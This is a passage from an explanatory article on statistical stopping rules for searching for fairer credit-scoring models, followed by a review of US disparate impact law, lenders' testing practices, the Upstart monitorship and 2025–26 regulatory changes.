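Letting the bank check after every model and stop whenever it likes makes the bound two and a half times as high after 101 models.

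### Why repeated looks are safe

The proof uses a bet like the one behind e-values in the previous section. Every model the training procedure could produce has a rank, from 0 for the fairest to 1 for the least fair. The chance that the next model beats the best one so far equals the best one's rank, so a rank of 0.05 means a 5% chance of improvement. Nobody can observe that rank, but the bank can bound it.

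A gambler bets that no model will come from the fairest share θ of this ranking. Each new model falls outside that share with probability 1 − θ, so at fair odds the gambler's money is multiplied by 1/(1 − θ) each time, and it is all lost when a model falls inside. Since nobody knows which θ to choose, the gambler spreads one dollar evenly over every value from 0 to 1. If V is the rank of the best model after t rounds, only the bets with θ below V survive, and they are worth

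$$\int_0^{V} \frac{1}{(1-\theta)^t}\, d\theta$$

If the best model still has a poor rank after many rounds, this sum is very large. But, as with e-values, the chance of ever having more than $20 is at most 1 in 20. Setting the integral equal to 20 and solving for V gives the formula for a δ of 0.05. The 5% limit applies to the whole search, so choosing a convenient time to stop can't raise it.

### How long the rule keeps a search going

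In the example with evenly spread gaps, a bank that used this bound would typically stop after about 30 models instead of ten. If the search gets stuck at a best gap of 0.05, the bank needs about 450 models before the bound falls to 0.001. That costs $45,000, although the bank values removing the entire gap at only $5,000.

This happens because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the search has been unlucky and any better model would have no gap at all. Hays and colleagues want strong evidence that continuing isn't worthwhile, and they don't claim to maximise the net value of a search. Getting that evidence can cost far more than the improvement it rules out would be worth. A bank might still pay for it to satisfy a court, but a firm that stops earlier has not necessarily stopped too soon.

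Stronger assumptions shorten the search by limiting the size of an improvement:

| Assumption about models fairer than the best so far | Largest average improvement on a gap of 0.05 | Largest expected reduction after 101 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.0037 |
| The fairer they are, the rarer (or at least no more common) | 0.025 | 0.0018 |
| None has a gap below 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |

The firm has to believe the assumption, including any number in it such as 0.03, before the search. A firm that wants to finish early has a motive to believe the most convenient assumption, so an outside reviewer should ask for evidence.

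The value the bank places on a smaller gap matters even more. If it valued a percentage point at $100,000 instead of $1,000, a search stuck at 0.05 would have to continue for about 71,000 models. Hays and colleagues leave this value to the firm and to public debate. They note that the firm need not fix it in advance, because the bound remains valid at every step even if teams decide how much an improvement is worth as they see what is achievable. But a firm could also choose a value in order to justify stopping at once.

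Outsiders can work backwards from a firm's decision to stop. If a firm stops after 101 models with a smallest gap of 0.05, and another model would have cost $100, the bound justifies stopping only if reducing the gap by one percentage point is worth no more than about $270. A regulator could then ask whether that is a reasonable price for reducing discrimination.

### The retraining experiments

Hays and colleagues tested the method on predicting income in the Adult data, employment in Alabama, and mortgage approval in New York. They compared selection rates between White people and everyone else. For each task they used logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, almost entirely with default settings, and retrained them on random subsets of the data.

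To know each model's true gap, they treated the full dataset as the population and gave the developer a sample of only 3,000 people. They trained pools of 5,000 models and simulated searches by drawing models from them at random.

Within a pool, disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy varied by less than five. The exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity could lower accuracy by about five points. These ranges describe the extremes, and most models were much closer together. The standard deviation of the disparity was between 1.0 and 2.1 points in eight of the nine combinations of task and model type, and 5.2 points for the mortgage forests.

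Most of the benefit came early. After about 60 models, the true expected reduction from one more was hundredths of a percentage point in every combination, and in several it was extremely small after fewer than ten. This is the best answer to the fear of an endless search, at least for plain retraining. The bound fell more slowly, so a developer relying on it would usually have stopped tens of models later than one with full knowledge. The delay was longer for logistic regression and for all the mortgage models.

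They also tried a version that estimates the size of an improvement from the data. It uses an initial batch of models (74 when δ is 5%) to set a cutoff about a third of the way up from the smallest gap. It then measures how far later models fall below that cutoff on average, and assumes that improvements on even fairer models would be no larger. This gave slightly worse bounds, because the method has to divide the 5% failure probability among three estimates. After 101 models, that raises the bound on the chance of an improvement from 0.073 to 0.083, and in these tests the better estimate of size did not make up for the increase.

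Lenders' data would probably give different results. Hays and colleagues say credit developers often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records and far more detailed features. They expect models trained on larger samples to vary less, so retraining would help less, and each model would cost more to train. Both effects would justify shorter searches, but the experiments didn't test this.

### When measured gaps are wrong

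The proof is simplest if the firm can measure every model's gap exactly. Simulations of that case ran 225,000 searches for each combination of task and method, and the bound failed fewer than ten times across all combinations. A 5% failure rate would have allowed more than 11,000 failures per combination, so the bound was very conservative.

With real measurements, the best model's true gap tends to exceed its measured gap because of the winner's curse. The difference is the model's *selection effect*. Hays and colleagues assume that the expected selection effect does not shrink as the search continues and the lowest measured gap falls.

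Suppose the best model has a measured gap of 0.05 and a true gap of 0.06, so its selection effect is 0.01. A new model then has a measured gap of 0.04. If its selection effect is also at least 0.01, its true gap is at least 0.05, and the real improvement is no larger than the measured one. A bound on measured improvements then applies to real ones too. But if the new model's true gap is also 0.04, the real improvement is 0.02, twice the measured one, and the bound may be too low. The assumption rules this out only on average.

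The bound often failed in the experiments. This table shows the share of simulated searches in which the true expected reduction exceeded the bound at some point. The target was at most 5%. The Fairlearn rows are for the same model types trained with a limit on the selection-rate gap.

| Method | Income | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 7.7% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
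| Boosted trees | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression, Fairlearn | 21.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Random forest, Fairlearn | 27.3% | 48.4% | 4.5% |
| Boosted trees, Fairlearn | 14.6% | 47.5% | 0.0% |

The simulated searches ended after 100 models, so longer searches could only have failed more often. Failures were most common where the gaps were small. The employment forests had an average gap of 3.2 points, while every mortgage method averaged more than 16. This makes sense because the bound is proportional to the lowest measured gap. When that gap is near zero, the bound leaves almost no room for improvement, even if the model's true gap is several points.

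Hays and colleagues attribute the problem to their simulation, which uses a finite pool of models. Often only one model in the pool has a given measured gap, so an unusually lucky or unlucky measurement isn't averaged with others. They expect selection effects to behave more smoothly when a firm draws from an unlimited supply of models. That is plausible, but they have not shown it on real searches. Their plots of selection effects are also hard to use as evidence, because the paper prints the inequality in the opposite direction from what the proof needs. Until someone tests the assumption further, a firm with a small sample and a small measured gap shouldn't treat the 5% as reliable.

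Even a valid bound describes only how much further searching would help. In the earlier example of 100 models that all had a true gap of 0.10, the lowest measured gap averaged 0.002 when the errors were independent. Under the bound, the expected reduction from another model would be about 0.00015 or less. The bank would be right to stop, since another such model wouldn't help, but its chosen model would still have a gap of 0.10. The bank has to test that gap separately on new data.

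### Which searches the bound covers

The bound requires independent draws from a training procedure that the firm fixed in advance. The procedure may choose at random among model types, hyperparameters and preprocessing variants, so random search qualifies. It may also set a minimum accuracy, with the firm discarding any model that falls short and training another. If half of the models fail, each acceptable one costs twice as much, which raises c and justifies stopping sooner.

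A narrow procedure can satisfy the same rule. A lender could change only the random seed, train several hundred nearly identical models, and correctly certify that another seed isn't worth trying. A search over imputation methods or model types might still find a much smaller gap. The certificate applies only to the procedure used, so a reviewer should look at which choices the search varied before looking at the bound.

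The formula does not cover adaptive searches such as FairBO, Fair TPE and the evolutionary algorithms, because they use earlier results to decide what to train next. Once such a search finds a promising region, its next model may be much more likely to set a record than a random draw, and the formula would understate that chance. Hays and colleagues leave this case to future work.

A team could get around the problem by treating one complete adaptive search as a single draw and repeating it with new random starting points. But if each search trains 100 models, the 101 repeats needed for a bound of 0.073 would require 10,100 training runs, while random search reaches the same bound with 101 runs.

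## Who runs these searches, and what does the law require?

A stopping rule is useful to a firm only if it has a reason to search. US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mainly because federal law could make them liable for unequal results they never intended. Since 2025 the federal government has withdrawn much of this pressure.

### Disparate impact in three steps

US civil rights law distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment is deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic, while disparate impact is using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the employer's education and test requirements kept many Black workers out of better jobs. The Court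 held that such requirements are unlawful unless the business needs them, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how a case proceeds:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

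The defendant's burden depends on the law. This was the wording in the statutes and regulations in 2024:

| Law | Area | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest |
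| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | The practice meets a legitimate business need |

The less discriminatory alternative enters at the third step, which resembles the reverse form of the search problem, that of finding the least disparity among models whose error is within ε of the best. The law has never settled how large ε may be. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", and others only "comparably" effective. The Supreme Court chose the stricter wording, "equally effective", for employment in 1989. Congress overrode that decision in 1991 by restoring the law as it stood the day before the decision, when the courts had no clear standard either. The federal housing department adopted the stricter wording in 2020 and dropped it in 2023.

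This difference can change the outcome of a case. Among the six configurations in the first section, a strict reading would allow only A, while a tolerance of half a percentage point would also allow C, whose gap is half as large as A's.

It is also unclear how much an alternative may cost. In 2015 and 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, took action against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota over interest mark-ups by car dealers. The alternative pricing policies the CFPB listed would all have reduced the lenders' income, so it evidently didn't think an alternative had to be free.

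### The argument for a duty to search

A rejected applicant who reaches the third step has to find a fairer model, usually without the lender's data or the money to train hundreds of candidate models. Black and colleagues therefore want the lender to search. They argue that, because of model multiplicity, a less discriminatory model almost always exists, but developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find it. Developers already compare candidate models, so measuring disparity at the same time costs them far less than a separate search would cost an outsider years later.

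They argue that, at the second step, a lender can hardly call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with less disparity. The lender should therefore have to prove, as part of its business justification, that it made such a search. Even if the court accepted the search as reasonable, the applicant could still win by producing a better alternative that the lender had missed.

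No court had ruled on a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives when Black and colleagues wrote, but they found partial precedents. In 1971 a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative had less racial impact. Under the federal hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, employers should also make a reasonable effort to find such alternatives. Most authorities, however, require the person suing to prove that an alternative exists.

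In 2019, Scherer, King and Mrkonich reached a different conclusion from the same facts. They thought it unfair to punish an employer for missing a model it didn't know about, so they would hold it liable for past harm only if it had considered a fairer model and rejected it. This rule gives firms a reason not to look, because an employer that trains only one model can never reject a fairer one. A duty to search would stop employers from using ignorance as a defence.

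### Objections to the duty

The most practical objection is cost. Black and colleagues reply that some steps, such as measuring disparity during tuning, cost very little, and that a firm should spend more when the disparity is larger. Collecting new data is expensive, but it may improve accuracy enough to recover the expense.

They also cite FairPlay, a company that tests models for lenders, which found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. They take this as a sign that money is the main constraint. It may be, but the winner's curse would produce the same pattern. The example supports their point only if the alternatives also did well on new data.

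Others, like the critic quoted in the previous section, complain that the duty has no clear limits. Black and colleagues would judge a search partly by best practices that independent research has shown to work, which can change as methods improve. A standard based on what other lenders do would be weak, because many of them do very little. Black and colleagues also expect firms to record why they stopped searching, and the stopping rule could supply that reason for a random search.

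The hardest objection is critics' fear that choosing a model for its smaller racial disparity is itself disparate treatment, since the lender has to know or estimate each applicant's race to measure that disparity. Critics cite two Supreme Court decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because almost everyone who qualified was white. In 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

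Black and colleagues answer that the firefighters in *Ricci* had already prepared for and taken the exam, whereas nobody is entitled to be judged by a particular model that a lender hasn't yet adopted. The admissions decision was about using race to decide on individual applicants. In a search, the developer trains models without race and uses race only to compare the models' overall results, so every applicant then faces the same model.

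This answer is strongest for random search. An algorithm such as FairBO uses each measured disparity to choose the next configuration to train, so information about race influences the model indirectly, even though race is never an input. Black and colleagues accept that some techniques are legally uncertain. They also say that a search can't fix every model. If tenant-screening software relies on eviction and criminal records that reflect discrimination, they would rather landlords stopped using it than looked for its fairest version.

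### How lenders test their models

Black and colleagues' interviewees for *The Fair Lending Model* included engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a unit responsible for fair lending. These lenders typically first rate a model's risk, and they give the most thorough testing to models that approve or price loans.

To avoid disparate treatment, staff review the model's features one by one. They look for protected characteristics and close substitutes, and ask whether each feature has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Some staff sort features into green, yellow and red lists, where red means banned and yellow means the feature needs more analysis.

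High-risk models then go through a disparate impact test, often using the adverse impact ratio. Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely know applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses using a method the CFPB described in 2014. Errors in these estimates can make a gap look smaller than it is, as the section on certification showed. One engineer said that firms mostly test for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

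Lenders don't agree on what counts as a problem. One compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical difference between groups. A model that exactly reproduced past disparities would pass this test. A lawyer at another firm saw little value in statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, because it was unclear what the firm would change in response to the results.

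### Dropping one feature at a time

When a model fails the test, most lenders in the study use *drop-one analysis* to look for an alternative. They remove one feature, retrain the model, record its accuracy and disparity, then put the feature back and repeat with the next one. A model with 40 features therefore produces 40 alternatives.

Drop-one analysis is easy to carry out and explain to an examiner, but it misses any improvement that requires two changes. Suppose a model uses both postcode and local house prices, which contain much the same information. If the lender drops either one, the model relies more on the other and the gap stays at 0.10. Dropping both might reduce the gap to 0.06, but a drop-one analysis would not include that run. Testing every pair would take another 780 training runs and would still leave the model type and hyperparameters unchanged.

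Several interviewees knew that drop-one analysis was outdated, and one engineer said it no longer works. Firms keep using it mainly for legal reasons. Many interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that they may not use demographic data at all while building a model, which rules out most methods from the research literature. Regulators had also accepted drop-one analysis in the past and had not clearly approved anything newer. A former regulator said that most companies do nothing beyond this analysis.

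A few firms do much more, training thousands of candidate models with different design choices and picking the fairest one whose performance is within 1 to 2% of the best. One engineer's legal department approved a search over features and hyperparameters because the firm used demographic data only to score models after training, which the department considered far enough from the decision. Another engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other, and found them far more effective than dropping features.

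### Who decides whether to use the alternative

A lender that finds a fairer model may not adopt it. The fair lending team gives advice, but the business side decides how much performance to give up and may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some firms allow no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

With a limit that strict, a thorough search may achieve nothing. Retraining the same model with a new random seed can change its AUC by more than that. Two interviewees also thought the standard inconsistent, because lenders often tolerate a larger decline before they retrain an ageing model. One mentioned declines of 2.5 to 5%. Lenders who accept a loss of that size by putting off retraining have little obvious reason to reject a fairer model over a smaller loss.

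Lenders also prepare documents for regulators to justify the disparities they leave in place. These documents list the alternatives the lenders found and why they rejected them. One engineer said many institutions care more about having a search that looks credible to a regulator than about finding better models.

### The wall between modellers and demographic data

Many lenders don't let the people who build models see information about applicants' race. A separate compliance team holds the demographic data and runs the tests. This separation is meant to prevent race from entering a model and to help the lender show that it didn't.

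At some firms modellers may not even see the test results. They learn only that a model has failed and must be changed, not which group was affected or by how much. An engineer described long exchanges in which modellers tried to fix a problem without seeing the analysis. This arrangement was manageable when models were small and quick to rebuild, but it makes a search over thousands of configurations nearly impossible, because nobody can both train the models and see the data needed to compare them. Some lenders now let one team finish the most accurate model and then test it for disparate impact.

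One lender lets modellers submit a model to an automatic bias estimator, which reports on disparity without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits the number of submissions because, as its lawyer explained, someone who ran 150 versions could infer demographic information.

The lender introduced this cap for legal reasons, but it also limits overfitting, because the lowest of ten measured gaps is usually closer to its true value than the lowest of 100.

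But a cap on runs also stops modellers from finding models that really are fairer. A lender concerned only about overfitting could allow more runs and rely on a separate test set. The compliance team is well placed to hold that set, even if it no longer does all the testing during development.

### What the interviews can show

The study included 35 people from dozens of organisations, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and referrals. A sample like this can show that a practice exists and how the people involved explain it, but not what share of US lenders use drop-one analysis or train thousands of models. "Most" here means most of the people who discussed the subject.

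The sample probably makes lenders look more active than they are. It includes nobody from smaller financial institutions, and people who care about fairness may have been more willing to talk. Participants also had reasons to describe their own work favourably, so their admissions about weak searches are more convincing than their praise. Four of the six researchers had already argued for a duty to search in the 2024 law article. This doesn't invalidate the interview evidence, but it is relevant to the study's conclusion that voluntary efforts fall short.

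Interviewees said that routine examinations by regulators influenced their work much more than the risk of a lawsuit. Bank examiners can visit and ask for records without waiting for a complaint, while the agency that enforces employment law acts almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said the lender would not review its models at all without the legal risk.

### The Upstart monitorship

Lenders rarely publish their searches, so the best-documented case comes from an unusual agreement with Upstart, a lending platform that uses machine learning and data about borrowers' education to assess and price loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using this data could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil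 rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for alternatives if a disparity was statistically significant and large enough to matter. For approvals, that meant an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. In data from early 2022, Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate criterion may have a fairer alternative.

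The tests produced no strong evidence that individual features were standing in for race, national origin or sex. Some features could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they predicted repayment. The tests could not rule out that the model combined several harmless features into a substitute for race.

The monitor searched for alternatives by varying the features and hyperparameters. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, write that the monitor tried every possible subset of features. This can be literally true only if there were few candidate features, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

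The monitor estimated how much the current model's performance might vary to decide whether an alternative was good enough. Upstart's main measure combined errors in predicting default and early repayment. The monitor calculated a 95% range of 20 points on either side of the model's average score, and a 68% range of 10 points. It presumed any alternative within the current model's likely range would meet Upstart's business needs. It also refused to recommend a model that created a new disparity for another group.

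The monitor found more than one viable alternative. One was within 10 points of the current model and significantly reduced the disparities in approval for Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further but was only within the 20-point range. Upstart adopted none of them, because it had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The process had taken nearly two years.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

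Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but not its standard for judging alternative models, which the company said would make its own models unacceptably less accurate. The two sides could not resolve this disagreement, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart proposed its own method for finding alternatives and claimed it could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate those claims, as the parties acknowledged in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

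There is a good statistical reason to question the monitor's standard. Two models tested on the same people tend to do well or badly together, so a lender can measure the difference between them more precisely than the performance of either. Suppose the current model has error scores of 1,000, 1,010, 980, 1,012 and 1,018 on five parts of the data, an average of 1,004. The 95% range around that average is about 13 points either way. If an alternative scores eight points worse on every part, its average is still well within that range, even though it is consistently worse. The standard also has the odd effect of making lenders with little data accept larger losses in performance, because their ranges would be wider.

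The best reply from the monitor, Relman Colfax, is that past data don't capture all the uncertainty. A small, consistent difference on old loans may disappear or reverse when the economy changes, so a court could reasonably treat the two models as equivalent. The monitor conceded that a court might instead require an alternative to match the current model's measured performance exactly, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt fairer models, no matter how elaborate their testing.

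Statistics can show whether a loss is real, but not whether a lender should accept it. A lender could compare the estimated loss in dollars with the number of additional people who would get loans, but someone would still have to decide what trade-off is acceptable. Upstart, the monitor and the advocacy groups agreed that regulators should give clearer guidance on this.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

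For a while that guidance seemed to be coming. In a 2024 report, the CFPB said it had directed lenders to set up a process for considering less discriminatory models and to document the business needs their models served. But in a 2025 memo, the agency said it would no longer examine or penalise lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone, which almost ended its reviews for disparate impact. An executive order then described disparate impact liability as unconstitutional.

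In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It had finalised the change by June 2026, when Black and colleagues published their interviews. They point out that the change doesn't settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

The case law on disparate impact in lending is unsettled. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it. One appeals court said in 2005 only that the Act appeared to permit such claims, and another relied in 1981 on the regulations' endorsement of them. A lender can now argue that this support is gone. Mortgage lenders have less room to argue, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

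A non-mortgage lender in the United States therefore has no clear federal instruction to search for a fairer model, but it could still face a lawsuit for using an unfair one. If the interviewees were right that examinations mattered more than lawsuits, many lenders will probably search less. The interviews took place before most of these changes, so they can't show whether this has happened.

### State and European rules

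Rules written specifically for AI rarely require firms to compare alternative models. Black and colleagues noted in 2024 that proposals for audits and impact assessments would mostly require firms to measure and document disparities, without specifying what to do about them. Colorado's AI act, as first passed that year, required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but did not require a search for a fairer model.

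California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing and its response to the results relevant evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that had compared several models and chosen a fairer one could use this in its defence, but the regulations don't require the comparison.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires their providers to examine the data for possible biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A provider could search for alternative models as one such measure, but the Act doesn't require it. Under strict conditions, the Act allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, which is clearer permission than US lenders have.

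Black and colleagues found that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost never include routine inspections, the part of US fair lending enforcement that their interviewees considered most effective.
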